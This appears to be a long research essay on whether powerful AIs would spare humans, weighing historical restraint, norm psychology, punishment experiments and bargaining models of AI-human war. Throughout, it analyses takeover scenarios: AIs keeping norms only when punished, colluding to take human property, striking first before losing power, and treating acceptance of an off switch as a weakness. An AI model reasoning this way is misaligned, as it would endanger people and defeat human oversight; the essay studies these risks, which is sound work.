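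Mutualism can also be good for a species and terrible for its members. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, and farmers usually kill those raised for meat at about six weeks old. Brennan-Marquez points out that domestication has spared some cats the work of finding food. Being useful to an AI could leave people as well off as those cats or as badly off as the chickens.

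### AI as humanity's descendants

Hanson sees AIs as our descendants rather than an alien species. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. By "descendants" he means future things that resemble us because we caused them to, and that tend to produce more things like themselves. Children inherit DNA, but a novel can also have descendants if it inspires others to write similar books. AIs inherit much of human culture and may pass it on to their successors, so Hanson thinks we should treat them as our children.

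One of Hanson's readers objected that biologists rarely use the word this way. Another pointed out that people love particular children and feel attached to humanity, rather than caring about descendants as such. Even if Hanson's definition is right, his argument is about why people should indulge AIs, not about whether AIs would spare people, which is the question here.

Hamilton's rule shows why the second does not follow from the first. A mother and her grown son are equally related to each other, by 1/2. Her help can enable him to have more children, but if she is past childbearing and no longer helps with her grandchildren, his help brings no reproductive benefit. B is then zero, and selection does not favour his helping her. Many people still care for their aged parents out of love, duty or both, but descent alone does not account for this. Hanson himself writes in Overcoming Bias'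 *AI is Acceleration* that descendants eventually became strong enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors. He expects AIs to do the same, and to change their values over time.

Shared descent might bind AIs more closely to each other than to us. Two copies of a model have identical parameters, which makes them more alike than any siblings. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions an old science-fiction idea that aliens related like ants might cooperate very well without any general sympathy for outsiders. The comparison with ants is loose because developers decide which models to copy, and they have so far had little reason to favour those that sacrifice themselves for their copies.

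Hanson also accuses people who fear AI of treating it as a hostile "other". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (January 2024). He agrees that people have often mistaken harmless difference for danger, but notes that it is reasonable to fear someone whose difference is that he likes to murder. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because developers will shape them for roles in a human economy, and expects law and social pressure to restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have humanlike values. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would still bind AIs that held most of the hard power.

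Hanson also argues that human values would drift a long way even without AI, so it makes little sense to fear AIs more than our biological descendants. Carlsmith replies that if future humans would create a world we found worthless, even on reflection, that would be a reason to influence their values too, and it would not make a worthless future created by AIs any better. He still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about one generation trying to control what later ones care about.

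A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on different grounds, arguing that clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't see themselves as one side. AIs might be just as divided, and an AI planning a takeover would have to tell other AIs about its plan, and they might expose it. Another commenter replied that if few of the AIs were reliably on our side, their divisions might make no difference to us. The Spaniards, for example, conquered Mexico even though they quarreled among themselves.

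## Norms

India keeps outsiders away from North Sentinel Island, although few Indians have met a Sentinelese or would gain anything from their survival. Its officials are following a rule. Such rules can protect people whom the strong neither pity nor regard as family, so an AI without a childhood or relatives might still follow them. Barnett and Byrnes disagree about whether it would keep following them when it could gain by breaking them.

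### Two reasons to follow a norm

A norm is a rule that members of a group mostly follow, expect each other to follow and penalise each other for breaking. Queueing is a norm in many countries, and Nunuku's law was one among the Moriori. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes people's capacity for norms as a tendency to learn their community's rules, follow them and punish anyone who doesn't.

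People may follow a norm because it benefits them or because breaking it would feel wrong. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep his customers will cheat a tourist he never expects to see again, but one who follows the norm intrinsically will not. Theriault, Young and Feldman Barrett (2021) make a similar distinction, which they trace to Adam Smith. Someone who cared only about reputation would want only to appear to follow norms. But people also feel an obligation to do what others expect even when they aren't seeking any reward, which Theriault and colleagues call a "sense of should".

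A party's motive for restraint matters most when it no longer has an incentive to hold back, as with the raider who spares a village. A very powerful party often lacks that incentive because it has no punishment to fear.

### Barnett's argument

In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues roughly as follows:

1. Theft, fraud and violence usually fail to benefit the people who try them, because others punish them.
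2. That is the main reason why most people rarely plan such things.
3. People developed the relevant norms and institutions by trial and error, rather than inheriting them biologically.
4. Rational AIs that faced similar problems would find similar norms useful.
5. So AIs would tend to adopt those norms even without human instincts.

Barnett supports the second claim with the example of students who cheat with ChatGPT. Many presumably know it is wrong but do it anyway because it works. He expects schools to respond by changing the incentives, perhaps by making students do all their work under supervision. For the third claim, he cites property rights, contract law and financial institutions. People adopted these because they made cooperation easier, and only later came to feel that they ought to respect property and keep contracts.

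He also draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that differing aims alone do not explain why rational states go to war. War destroys things, so there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer. Barnett imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and is about as capable as a human. If the law let it own property, it could get more paperclips by buying them than by stealing them and risking deactivation. He makes an exception for AIs that value stealing for its own sake, but thinks few possible agents are like that.

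### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes doubts that crime usually fails. He says he has never weighed the costs and benefits of theft or murder, because he doesn't consider committing them. He suspects that if people studied how to get away with such crimes as seriously as they study a new profession, they would find opportunities with almost no risk of getting caught. His example is a former boss, whom he considers a sociopath, who took too much credit for other people's work, pressured students with insecure visas, and became head of research at a major university. One career is weak evidence of how often such behaviour succeeds, and Byrnes acknowledges that many sociopaths are in prison.

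If he is right, though, crime is rare because most people don't look for opportunities to commit it, so its rarity doesn't show that opportunities are scarce. An AI without that reluctance would keep looking for them.

Byrnes can accept most of Barnett's history of institutions. He thinks people inherit a drive to follow whichever norms prevail among those they respect, so his argument isn't affected by banks being a recent invention. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, challenges him more directly. She rejects the theory that humans genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms, and offers an account based on cultural evolution instead. If people learn even the wish to follow norms, an AI might be able to learn it too. But this would not show that every rational agent would learn it, since a child who learns norms already wants food, comfort and affection from the people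 teaching her.

Byrnes also argues that Fearon's bargains could be terrible for humans. If an AI expected to gain by starting a pandemic, even with a 40% chance of getting caught, people could pay it not to. But that would be extortion, and the same AI or another could demand far more five minutes later.

Fearon's own model shows why the terms would get worse. Let two sides dispute a prize worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost it c. The most that humans could then keep in a peaceful bargain is

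1 − p + c.

If p is 0.5 and c is 0.2, they could keep up to 70% of the prize. If p is 0.99 and c is 0.01, they could keep at most 2%. Both sides would still prefer the bargain to a war, so Fearon's reasoning can explain peace between very unequal parties even if the weaker one keeps very little.

Barnett replies that AIs would make the economy so much larger that humans could still retire comfortably. That is possible, since 2% of an enormous economy might be plenty. But by the same calculation, humans get nothing once the AI is certain to win without losing anything itself.

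### Approval Reward

Byrnes proposes that intrinsic norm-following comes from what he calls "Approval Reward". Suppose Ann is talking to Zoe, whom she admires. Zoe smiles, and Ann's brain responds to Zoe's pleasure with a reward signal. People usually notice each other's feelings most strongly when they make eye contact or speak to each other, so at that moment Zoe is probably thinking about Ann. Ann therefore learns to want Zoe to be pleased with her, not just happy in general.

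This learning carries over when Zoe is absent and Ann only imagines what Zoe would think. Ann can then feel proud of returning a lost wallet even if nobody finds out. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes suggests that such signals occur thousands of times a day in most people. In *Social drives 1*, he traces them to a circuit that he thinks also produces sympathy for friends and pleasure at the suffering of enemies.

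It is less obvious why a wish for approval would make people punish others. A commenter on Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025) pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so the wish for approval might keep punishment going, but something else must have started it. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when one sister wants pizza and the other insists on sushi. From these quarrels, people learn that anger at a behaviour usually means disapproval of it. Someone can then impress an admirer of honesty by getting angry at liars. This is plausible, but Byrnes admitted he had not worked out how the brain comes to treat the annoying sister as an enemy.

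Approval Reward is a hypothesis, though some evidence fits it. In other animals, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for mating, parenting and fighting. In 2008 Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people and found that parts of the striatum, a region involved in reward, responded both to winning money and to reading that others thought well of them. In 2004 Dominique de Quervain and colleagues found that the striatum also became more active when men punished a partner who had abused their trust. But neither experiment rules out the possibility that people value approval because they have learned that it brings other benefits.

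Nobody has found the groups of neurons that Byrnes proposes. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes this part of the theory as speculative and oversimplified at best, and his revised version of May 2026 is still a preprint. He has also changed his mind about some of the details. In a June 2026 note on *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, one of his earlier accounts, he says readers probably shouldn't bother with it.

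Other researchers support the broader idea that people have an innate wish for respect. Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, argues that pride and shame evolved because they helped people get others to value them. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology proposes that pride makes people pursue respect when the benefits outweigh the sacrifices. If so, pride might often fail to stop people from breaking a norm when they gain enough by it, which would make people less reliable than Byrnes suggests.

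### How many people must enforce a norm

Byrnes estimates that about 1% of people are sociopaths who don't care about norms for their own sake, while the other 99% take pride in following them and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. Honest police officers can then expose corrupt ones. He suggests that if the proportions were reversed, anyone with access to weapons or tax money might steal, and so might the people whose job was to stop them.

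An invented example shows how much this could matter. Ten observers each have a 0.1 chance of noticing a violation, and only those committed to the norm will punish it. If each observer is committed with probability k, and they all act independently, then

P(punishment) = 1 − (1 − 0.1k)¹⁰.

This is about 65% when k is 0.99 and about 1% when k is 0.01. Suppose the penalty is three times what the violator gains. In the society where k is 0.99, someone who would gain $100 from a violation faces an average penalty of about $194 and does better to obey. In the society where k is 0.01, the average penalty is about $3.

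Deterrence in this example requires a chance of punishment above one-third, which corresponds to a k of only about 0.4. A norm can therefore survive with far fewer committed enforcers than Byrnes's 99%. However, better surveillance alone would not sustain the norm in the second society, because even if all ten observers noticed every violation, the chance that at least one of them was a committed enforcer would be less than 10%.

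Barnett could reply that societies pay people to enforce rules. A bounty for punishing violators would motivate selfish observers too, and the chance of punishment would return to about 65%. But selfish enforcers also take bribes. If the bounty is $50, a violator can offer slightly more to anyone who catches him. On average one of the ten observers does, so he expects to pay just over $50 in bribes and keep the rest of his $100. A higher bounty would make bribery more expensive, but it would also encourage false accusations. Real governments use auditors, courts and journalists to limit these problems, and rely on many of those people being honest when they could get away with corruption.

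### Punishment experiments

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested people's willingness to punish in a 2002 experiment with 240 students. In each round, students played in groups of four, and each player received 20 units of money. Every unit that a player put into a common project paid 0.4 units to each member, so it benefited the group but left the contributor worse off. In some rounds, players could then spend one unit to take three from another player. The experimenters changed the groups every round so that no two players met twice and nobody could gain later by punishing someone now.

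84% of the students punished at least once, usually targeting people who had contributed less than average. This favours Byrnes, because a purely selfish player would never have paid to punish. Contributions rose over time when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't, which favours Barnett's claim that good behaviour depends on incentives. But some students may have stopped contributing because they resented supporting free-riders, not because they wanted to free-ride themselves.

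In that experiment, the punishers had suffered from the low contributions. Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) tested whether people who had lost nothing would punish too. One player divided money with a second player who had none, while a third player watched and could pay to reduce the first player's earnings. Almost two-thirds of the third players punished unequal divisions. This is stronger evidence for Byrnes's view, since the punishers had no personal grievance and nothing to gain. But a single third player typically punished too lightly to make selfishness unprofitable, so it would have taken several to deter it.

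In 2007, Robert Kurzban and colleagues found that third parties spent much more on punishment when other people would learn what they had done. The punishers may have wanted approval, or they may have calculated that a reputation for fairness would benefit them.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tests intrinsic norm-following more directly, through online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic version, 55–70% followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money, even though they were anonymous. Barnett's incentives cannot easily explain this. But 30–45% broke the rule, far more than Byrnes's 1%. Most of them were surely not sociopaths, and many may have thought a pointless rule was not worth losing money over. People's respect for rules seems to vary with the rule and how much money they lose by obeying it, so dividing people into committed followers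 and sociopaths is too crude.

### Norms in different societies

Most early experiments used university students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006) ran similar games in fifteen populations, including foragers, herders and farmers. In every population some people paid to punish unfairness, and punished more as offers became more unequal. But the share of third parties who would punish someone for giving nothing ranged from under a third among the Tsimane of Bolivia to over 90% among the Gusii of Kenya.

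Some people punished unfairness in every society studied, which favours Byrnes, but the large variation between societies favours Barnett and Heyes. In a follow-up published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues found that people who bought more of their food in markets made fairer offers to strangers, and that larger communities punished unfairness more. We would expect this if people developed norms to help them deal with strangers. However, the players were anonymous, and being fair meant giving up money to a stranger who could do nothing in return. So even if people first adopted these norms because they were useful, many had come to follow them even when they gained nothing by it.

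The wish to punish doesn't always support cooperation. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran a public-goods game in sixteen cities. In some of them, including Athens and Muscat, players punished generous contributors so often that allowing punishment did little to increase contributions. People may also enforce norms that harm outsiders, like the custom that the Māori claimant Rakataau cited to justify killing the Moriori. Byrnes's drive helps maintain whatever norms a society has, so it protects the weak only where those norms protect them.

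### If AIs followed norms only when it paid

Companies and governments are a partial test, because they often pursue their own interests more ruthlessly than the people in them would. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's proposal argued that laws have still made many of them useful to society, and that people might manage misaligned AIs the same way. Byrnes replied that companies have also hidden the dangers of their products and lobbied to weaken the rules on them. He added that the people who run companies still need breathable air and a liveable planet. They can also refuse orders or report crimes, so the example does not show that laws would work if nobody inside the organisation cared about them.

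Byrnes thinks that if AIs followed norms only when doing so served their goals, "norm" would be a misleading word, and we should talk instead about rules that can survive attempts to break them. Such rules might still do a lot of good. A paperclip-seeking AI might be a reliable trading partner for years, as long as people could detect and punish violations. But we could infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it could escape punishment.

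Mutual benefit also gives powerful agents a better reason to respect one another than to respect the weak. AIs that traded with each other might uphold property rights among themselves while agreeing to take what humans owned. British settlers in Australia used courts and land titles to settle boundary disputes with one another, but these did not protect the Aboriginal people whose land they had taken.

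Barnett's incentives poorly explain the clearest historical cases of restraint. The Moriori kept Nunuku's law even when breaking it might have saved them, and India left the Sentinelese alone after Chau's death although it could easily have punished them. If AIs lacked intrinsic respect for norms, these cases would give us no reason to expect similar restraint from them.

Barnett limits the paperclip example to an AI of roughly human ability. For the longer term, he relies partly on AIs' fear of being overtaken, so their restraint would depend on believing they could become weak themselves.

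## Reciprocity and the possibility of reversal

A selfish agent may still spare others if they can hurt it now or might be able to later. Philosophers argued about how much of justice rests on this kind of prudence long before anyone applied the question to AI.

### Hobbes and Hume on equality

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), claimed that people are roughly equal in strength because even the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". A weaker man can kill a champion wrestler while he sleeps, and three weaker men can overpower him while he is awake. So nobody can count on keeping what he takes by force.

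Hobbes thought this equality led to conflict. People with similar abilities have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Because each is vulnerable, each also has a reason to strike first and to go on subduing others until nobody can threaten him. Fear of death inclines people towards peace, but Hobbes thought they would stay at war until they had a common power to keep them in awe.

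In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. In his view, people accept rules of property because the rules are useful to them, and we would gain nothing by keeping such rules with creatures who could not hurt us.

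Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves equally far above American Indians and had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. Men in many countries had also denied women any property. Hume thought men were strong enough to keep this up if they united, but that women could usually win over enough of them to break the alliance.

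*Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) argues that gentleness is poor protection for the powerless, because people can feel for almost any creature but mostly help those close to them. Zagorac also cites the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that humans could be the weak species if they met one with advanced technology. Under a very powerful AI, people might be worse off than the weak creatures Hume imagined, because Hume could assume that the stronger party felt human compassion.

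### When repeated dealings protect the weaker side

Game theorists can state the selfish case for restraint exactly. Suppose a strong kingdom trades with a weak neighbour every year, and could seize the neighbour's goods instead. Let R be the kingdom's yearly payoff while both sides keep the peace, and T its payoff in the year it seizes the goods. After that the neighbour never cooperates, and the kingdom gets P each year (this P is not the penalty in Thompson's model). The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the kingdom values next year's payoff compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now.

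Keeping the peace for ever is worth R/(1 − δ), while betrayal is worth T now plus δP/(1 − δ) later. A selfish kingdom therefore keeps the peace only if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Let T be 10 and R be 6. If P is 2, the threshold is 4/8, so the kingdom holds back if δ is at least 0.5. If P is 5, the threshold rises to 0.8. Once P reaches 6, no δ below 1 is high enough, because the kingdom does at least as well after the betrayal as it did before.

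Greater strength raises P, the payoff when both sides defect. A neighbour who can burn crops and close roads may leave a treacherous kingdom with very little, but a neighbour who can do neither can't stop the kingdom from farming the land it stole. The Spaniards broke their treaties with Cortés's local allies after the victory, when they would no longer lose most of their army by doing so. They need not have become greedier or less patient.

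A very long-lived AI might be extremely patient, but patience favours peaceful cooperation only while P is below R. If P is above R, a patient agent has even more to gain from betrayal, because it cares more about the years that follow.

The folk theorem, a more general result, points to the same conclusion. As *Repeated Games* explains it, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The more a strong player can secure alone, the less it has to leave for the others.

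In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied a milder kind of inequality. Players in their model could differ in how much money they started with, how much their contributions helped the group and how much they gained from the common fund. Extreme inequality prevented cooperation, which Hilbe told Nautilus was the team's most robust finding. But giving more money to more productive players could help cooperation. An online experiment with pairs of players supported the model, according to Nature Asia.

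These players could refuse to contribute but could not kill or rob each other, so the study probably understates the dangers of unequal power. It does suggest that AIs could be richer and more productive than people without ending cooperation, as long as people still had something to withhold.

### Killing when attack is cheap

In 1991, the primatologists Joseph Manson and Richard Wrangham compared chimpanzees with human foragers and proposed that groups of both species kill outsiders when they can do so at little risk. Chimpanzees travel in small parties whose membership keeps changing, so several males sometimes meet a lone member of a neighbouring community. They can hold him down and kill him with little danger to themselves.

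Later fieldwork fits this explanation. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings from 18 chimpanzee communities. Attackers typically outnumbered their victims by about eight to one. The researchers found only one suspected killing in four communities of bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. Bonobos usually travel in larger and more stable parties, so lone victims are harder to find, but bonobos may also be less aggressive.

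The low risk explains when chimpanzees attack, but they must also have a motive. Killing neighbours can win a community more territory and food. An AI that wanted nothing people had would lack that motive, even if an attack were safe.

### Reciprocity in war

Enemies at war have little goodwill to restrain them, so their conduct is a useful test of reciprocity. James Morrow (2007) examined how well states followed the laws of war when fighting each other in the twentieth century. One side's conduct tended to match the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. States followed the rules on poison gas better than those on the treatment of civilians. Governments can control the use of gas fairly closely, whereas any armed soldier can harm a civilian.

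A dispute over prisoners in the Second World War shows how such matching works. Each side could retaliate in kind because it held the other's soldiers. In October 1942, after learning that British and Canadian raiders had tied up captured Germans, Germany shackled more than a thousand prisoners, most of them Canadian. Britain and Canada responded by shackling a similar number of Germans, but stopped in December. Germany stopped the following year.

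Germany treated Soviet prisoners very differently. About 3.3 million of the 5.7 million it captured died, roughly two million of them by early 1942. German leaders had little fear of reprisals because they expected a quick victory and few of their men had been captured. But the Nazis also regarded Soviet lives as worthless, and prisoners went on dying after the Soviet Union had captured many Germans. Reciprocity protects prisoners only if their captors care enough about their own men, or about other ways the enemy might retaliate.

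### Retaliation now and reversal later

Even rulers whose subjects are too weak to retaliate now can worry about a reversal, in which the rulers lose their position. People also become weaker without any political change, by growing old or falling ill.

The prospect of old age and illness probably explains little of the restraint between peoples. A young Spaniard in Peru could expect to become an elderly Spaniard but never an Inca, so he had a selfish reason to support norms protecting elderly Spaniards but not norms protecting Incas. Losing a war or an office is different because it can put people at the mercy of those they once ruled.

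The historian Thucydides describes Athens besieging the small island of Melos in 416 BC. In his account, the Melians warned that if Athens ever fell, others would take revenge on it for its cruelty. The Athenians replied that they would accept that risk. When Melos surrendered, they killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Twelve years later Athens lost its war with Sparta, and the historian Xenophon writes that the Athenians feared they would now suffer what they had done to the Melians. Some of Sparta's allies did want to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused, citing the city's past services to Greece. It may also have wanted a counterweight to those allies.

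The Melians correctly warned Athens that it could fall, but the warning did not save them. When Athens did fall, it was not treated as it had treated Melos. The prospect of reversal restrains the strong only if they take it seriously and expect their later treatment to depend on how they behave now.

| What the strong party fears | Whom the fear tends to protect | Whether an AI might share it |
|---|---|---|
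| Retaliation | Anyone able to hurt it now | Yes, while people control something it needs |
| Ageing and illness | The old and sick of its own group | Not in the human form |
| Defeat or loss of office | Rivals who could take its place | Yes, if rivals or successors could overtake it |

### Taking turns in power

Elections make reversal frequent and fairly predictable. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul model two parties that must divide a fixed amount each period. The party in power decides the division, and each party's strength changes over time. The ruling party may leave something for its rival because it expects the same treatment when it loses power.

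*The dynamics of political compromise* (2000) finds that a ruling party's share of the benefits depends partly on whether it has been stronger than it is now at any point since it last took power. It also finds that requiring large majorities to make decisions, which people usually favour as a check on power, can reduce compromise. One possible reason is that such rules make losing power less painful, so a party has less to fear from breaking the compromise.

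A ruling party has more reason to compromise when it is more likely to lose power. Using the earlier numbers, suppose compromise gives each party 6 a year. The party in power can instead take 10 and leave its rival nothing, after which whoever holds power does the same. If a coin toss decides who rules each year, the party that broke the compromise averages 5 a year from then on (P = 5), so a party with a δ of 0.9 compromises. If the ruling party has a 90% chance of staying in power each year, P rises to about 6.4, and the same party takes everything. With these payoffs and this δ, compromise fails once the chance of staying in power exceeds about 78%.

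Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, similarly find that a wider range of efficient compromises can survive when power changes hands more often, in an economy where people also choose how much to work. This contradicts the economists Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson's argument that a secure, long-lived dictator will govern better than a "roving bandit". Acemoglu and colleagues answer that a group can still receive rewards after it leaves power, so it need not stay in office to care about the future. Lasting power mainly increases what the group can gain by breaking the compromise. They add that more frequent changes of power do not benefit every party.

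An AI that expected to rule permanently would be the extreme case, with a P of 10 in the example. Acemoglu and colleagues take the chances of losing power as given, but real rulers can try to change them. A president who fears prison after leaving office might treat the opposition well, or might cancel the election. The prospect of reversal can therefore make a strong party more dangerous if it thinks it can prevent the reversal by force. This is close to Hobbes's reason for striking first.

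### Goldstein's bargaining model

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs that have roughly human power and goals that conflict with ours. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of the resources in dispute, so a side that would win with probability p should accept any peaceful share above p(1 − d). If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side should accept anything over 40%, which leaves 20% to divide between them.

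The bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose humans think they have an 80% chance of winning, and the AIs think they have a 70% chance. Humans will then insist on 64% of the resources and the AIs on 56%, which adds up to 120%.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Scores on AI tests cannot be converted into odds of winning a war, and nobody has fought a war like this before. Even an AI's developers understand little of how it reaches its decisions. He admits that both sides could find a war equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. But he thinks that humans and AIs may analyse evidence differently, that people who regard AIs as obedient tools may assume humans are certain to win, and that either side might bluff.

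A shift in power can prevent a deal even if humans and AIs agree about who would probably win a war. Suppose they divide resources worth 1 in each of two years. Humans would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year, but only a 0.1 chance next year. War would destroy a fifth of the resources in each year from then on, and the winner would keep the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.12, to humans. If they wait, the AIs need concede only 0.08 next year, which is what humans could then expect from fighting. Even if the AIs gave them everything this year, humans would get only 1.08 in total, less than they could expect from fighting now. The AIs could promise more for next year, but nothing would make them keep the promise.

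Goldstein argues that shifts in power create a commitment problem, which can lead one side to attack before its rival grows stronger. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example. AI may gain power unusually fast because developers use more computing power, new abilities appear suddenly, or AI systems improve their successors. Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. For example, an AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

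Humans are now stronger than AIs but have reason to expect this to reverse. Barnett's argument about the elderly might suggest that humans should treat AIs well in the hope of similar treatment later. In Goldstein's model, the same expectation gives humans a reason to attack while they can still win, and gives AIs a reason to attack first.

Goldstein's other concern is that a war might have no natural limits. He describes a choice between limited and total war in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show it too.

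Enemies often settle such expectations without talking, by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are conspicuous lines, such as a coast, a border or the difference between nuclear and ordinary bombs, that each side expects the other to notice. Goldstein argues that many of these lines depend on the two sides having similar things to lose. Governments that spare enemy cities, for example, can hope to save their own. AIs might have no cities, civilians or territory, and a biological weapon would not hurt them. Their data centres may also stand inside human cities.

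Losses of the same kind matter more for limiting a war than for preventing one. In the repeated game, people can deter a stronger AI if they can make P low enough, and the punishment need not resemble the offence. Cutting off a data centre's electricity could deter an AI that has no civilians. But the two sides would find it harder to agree on how much electricity to cut in return for a bombed city, so a small conflict might still grow.

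Goldstein does not apply the model to AIs that are vastly stronger than people. He says it does not apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side's losses shrink as the difference in power grows. An AI that strong would have little reason to bargain, and Goldstein's three causes of war would no longer matter much.

### Barnett's two replies

Barnett makes different arguments for the near and distant future. In the near future, he thinks, an AI that started a pandemic would cause a recession and leave angry survivors who still controlled most of the physical world. Ordinary fear of retaliation could deter an AI as long as people kept that control.

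For the distant future, he relies on the claim that powerless people, like hunter-gatherers today, would be less worth harming. That is a good reason to expect fewer attacks meant to remove an opponent, but not to expect less theft. Suppose some land is worth 10 to an AI, and seizing it would mean losses of 30 while people have armies but only 1 once they don't. The people are then harmless, but the AI gains 9 by taking their land.

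Barnett's second reply is that AIs expecting stronger successors might protect less capable agents, including humans. The idea is coherent. Suppose each generation of AIs loses 10 units of value by sparing humans and gains 50 if the next generation spares it. Each generation would then gain by sparing humans if its successors would otherwise refuse to spare it.

Byrnes objects that AIs with no intrinsic concern for humans could all gain by agreeing to wipe humans out and take their property. In the example, the AIs could adopt a norm that protects only older AIs. Each generation would still receive its 50 and save the 10. The next generation would gain nothing by punishing its predecessors for what they did to humans, and it might inherit some of the property.

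Barnett could answer that such a norm would be unsafe for the AIs themselves. A generation that excluded humans for being weak and different would give its successors an excuse to do the same to it. This might worry an AI that expected its successors to be very unlike it. But the line between humans and AIs is conspicuous, so it makes a good focal point, and people have long kept to similar lines. White Americans upheld property rights among themselves for more than two centuries while enslaving Black people, and did not lose their own rights as a result.

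An AI might also try to avoid being overtaken by improving itself, building successors that shared its goals, or stopping people from developing rival systems. In the last case, its fear of stronger successors would be a reason to take power from humans. Barnett's argument works best for AIs that expect to be overtaken, cannot prevent it and believe that their successors will judge them by how they treated people. Hume's account of women suggests that the weak can also sometimes divide the strong by winning some of them over. To do this, people would need some AIs that cared about them or depended on them.

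### How much depends on being human

An agent needs very little human nature to fear retaliation. Chimpanzees seem to attack less when attacking is risky, and Thompson's paperclip-seeking AI trades when it expects people to punish theft. The third premise, that restraint depended on features both sides shared as humans, is therefore mostly false when the motive for restraint is fear of retaliation.

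The possibility of reversal plausibly gave powerful people something to fear. Every conqueror has had to sleep, has needed other people to fight for him, and has died within a few decades. Those limits gave the weak opportunities to resist, desert or wait for a less capable heir. An AI running on many computers, with machines to do its fighting, might have none of these limits. It would then lack a restraint that even the cruellest human rulers have faced, although it might be just as able to respond to threats as they were.

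## Human drives that made powerful groups more dangerous

An AI without human restraints might also lack some human reasons for violence. Powerful people have killed and enslaved others out of hatred, fear, and a desire for revenge or dominance, sometimes gaining nothing else from it. If these drives caused much of the violence in history, an AI without them might treat people better than human conquerors did, even if it felt no pity.

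### The case that AI would not want to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun are well-known defenders of this argument. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, whatever that goal is. He thinks people who expect intelligent machines to overthrow humans are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection produced that psychology in one species of primate, and a machine could be just as intelligent without it.

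Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) disputes the argument from conquest. According to this argument, humans have exterminated or domesticated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated others, so a superintelligent AI would do the same to us. Pinker replies that this confuses intelligence with motivation. Evolution is competitive, so human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources.

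In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. Orangutans are intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. But males of both species fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suggest that the drive for dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun similarly said in February 2026, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would want to only if people hardwired the desire into them.

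*The Selfish Machine* explains that, on this view, intelligent aliens might threaten us because they would have evolved too and could share our vices, whereas machines we build would not.

Some human drives are dangerous because nothing satisfies them. A conquistador who wanted only food and shelter could have stopped once he had them, but one who wanted to outrank other Spaniards always needed more than they had. People will also harm others for no material gain. In a 2011 experiment by Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann, players could pay a small sum, with no financial return, to destroy some of another player's money. About 11% did so when the victim would know who was responsible, and about 26% did when the victim might blame bad luck.

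In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" is misleading when applied to AI. An animal's goals are lasting drives tied to its own survival, but he thinks an AI has only narrow goals that depend on the task, and no self to preserve. He concedes that natural selection could eventually give AIs selfish drives if they copied themselves in the wild over millions of generations, and he supports a ban on releasing systems that can do this. An AI might also pick up human vices more directly, from its training text.

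### What power does to people

If power itself makes people crueller, history could overstate the danger from AI in another way, because power may not have the same effect on an AI. Many psychologists have suggested that power weakens empathy, but the evidence is mixed and often poor.

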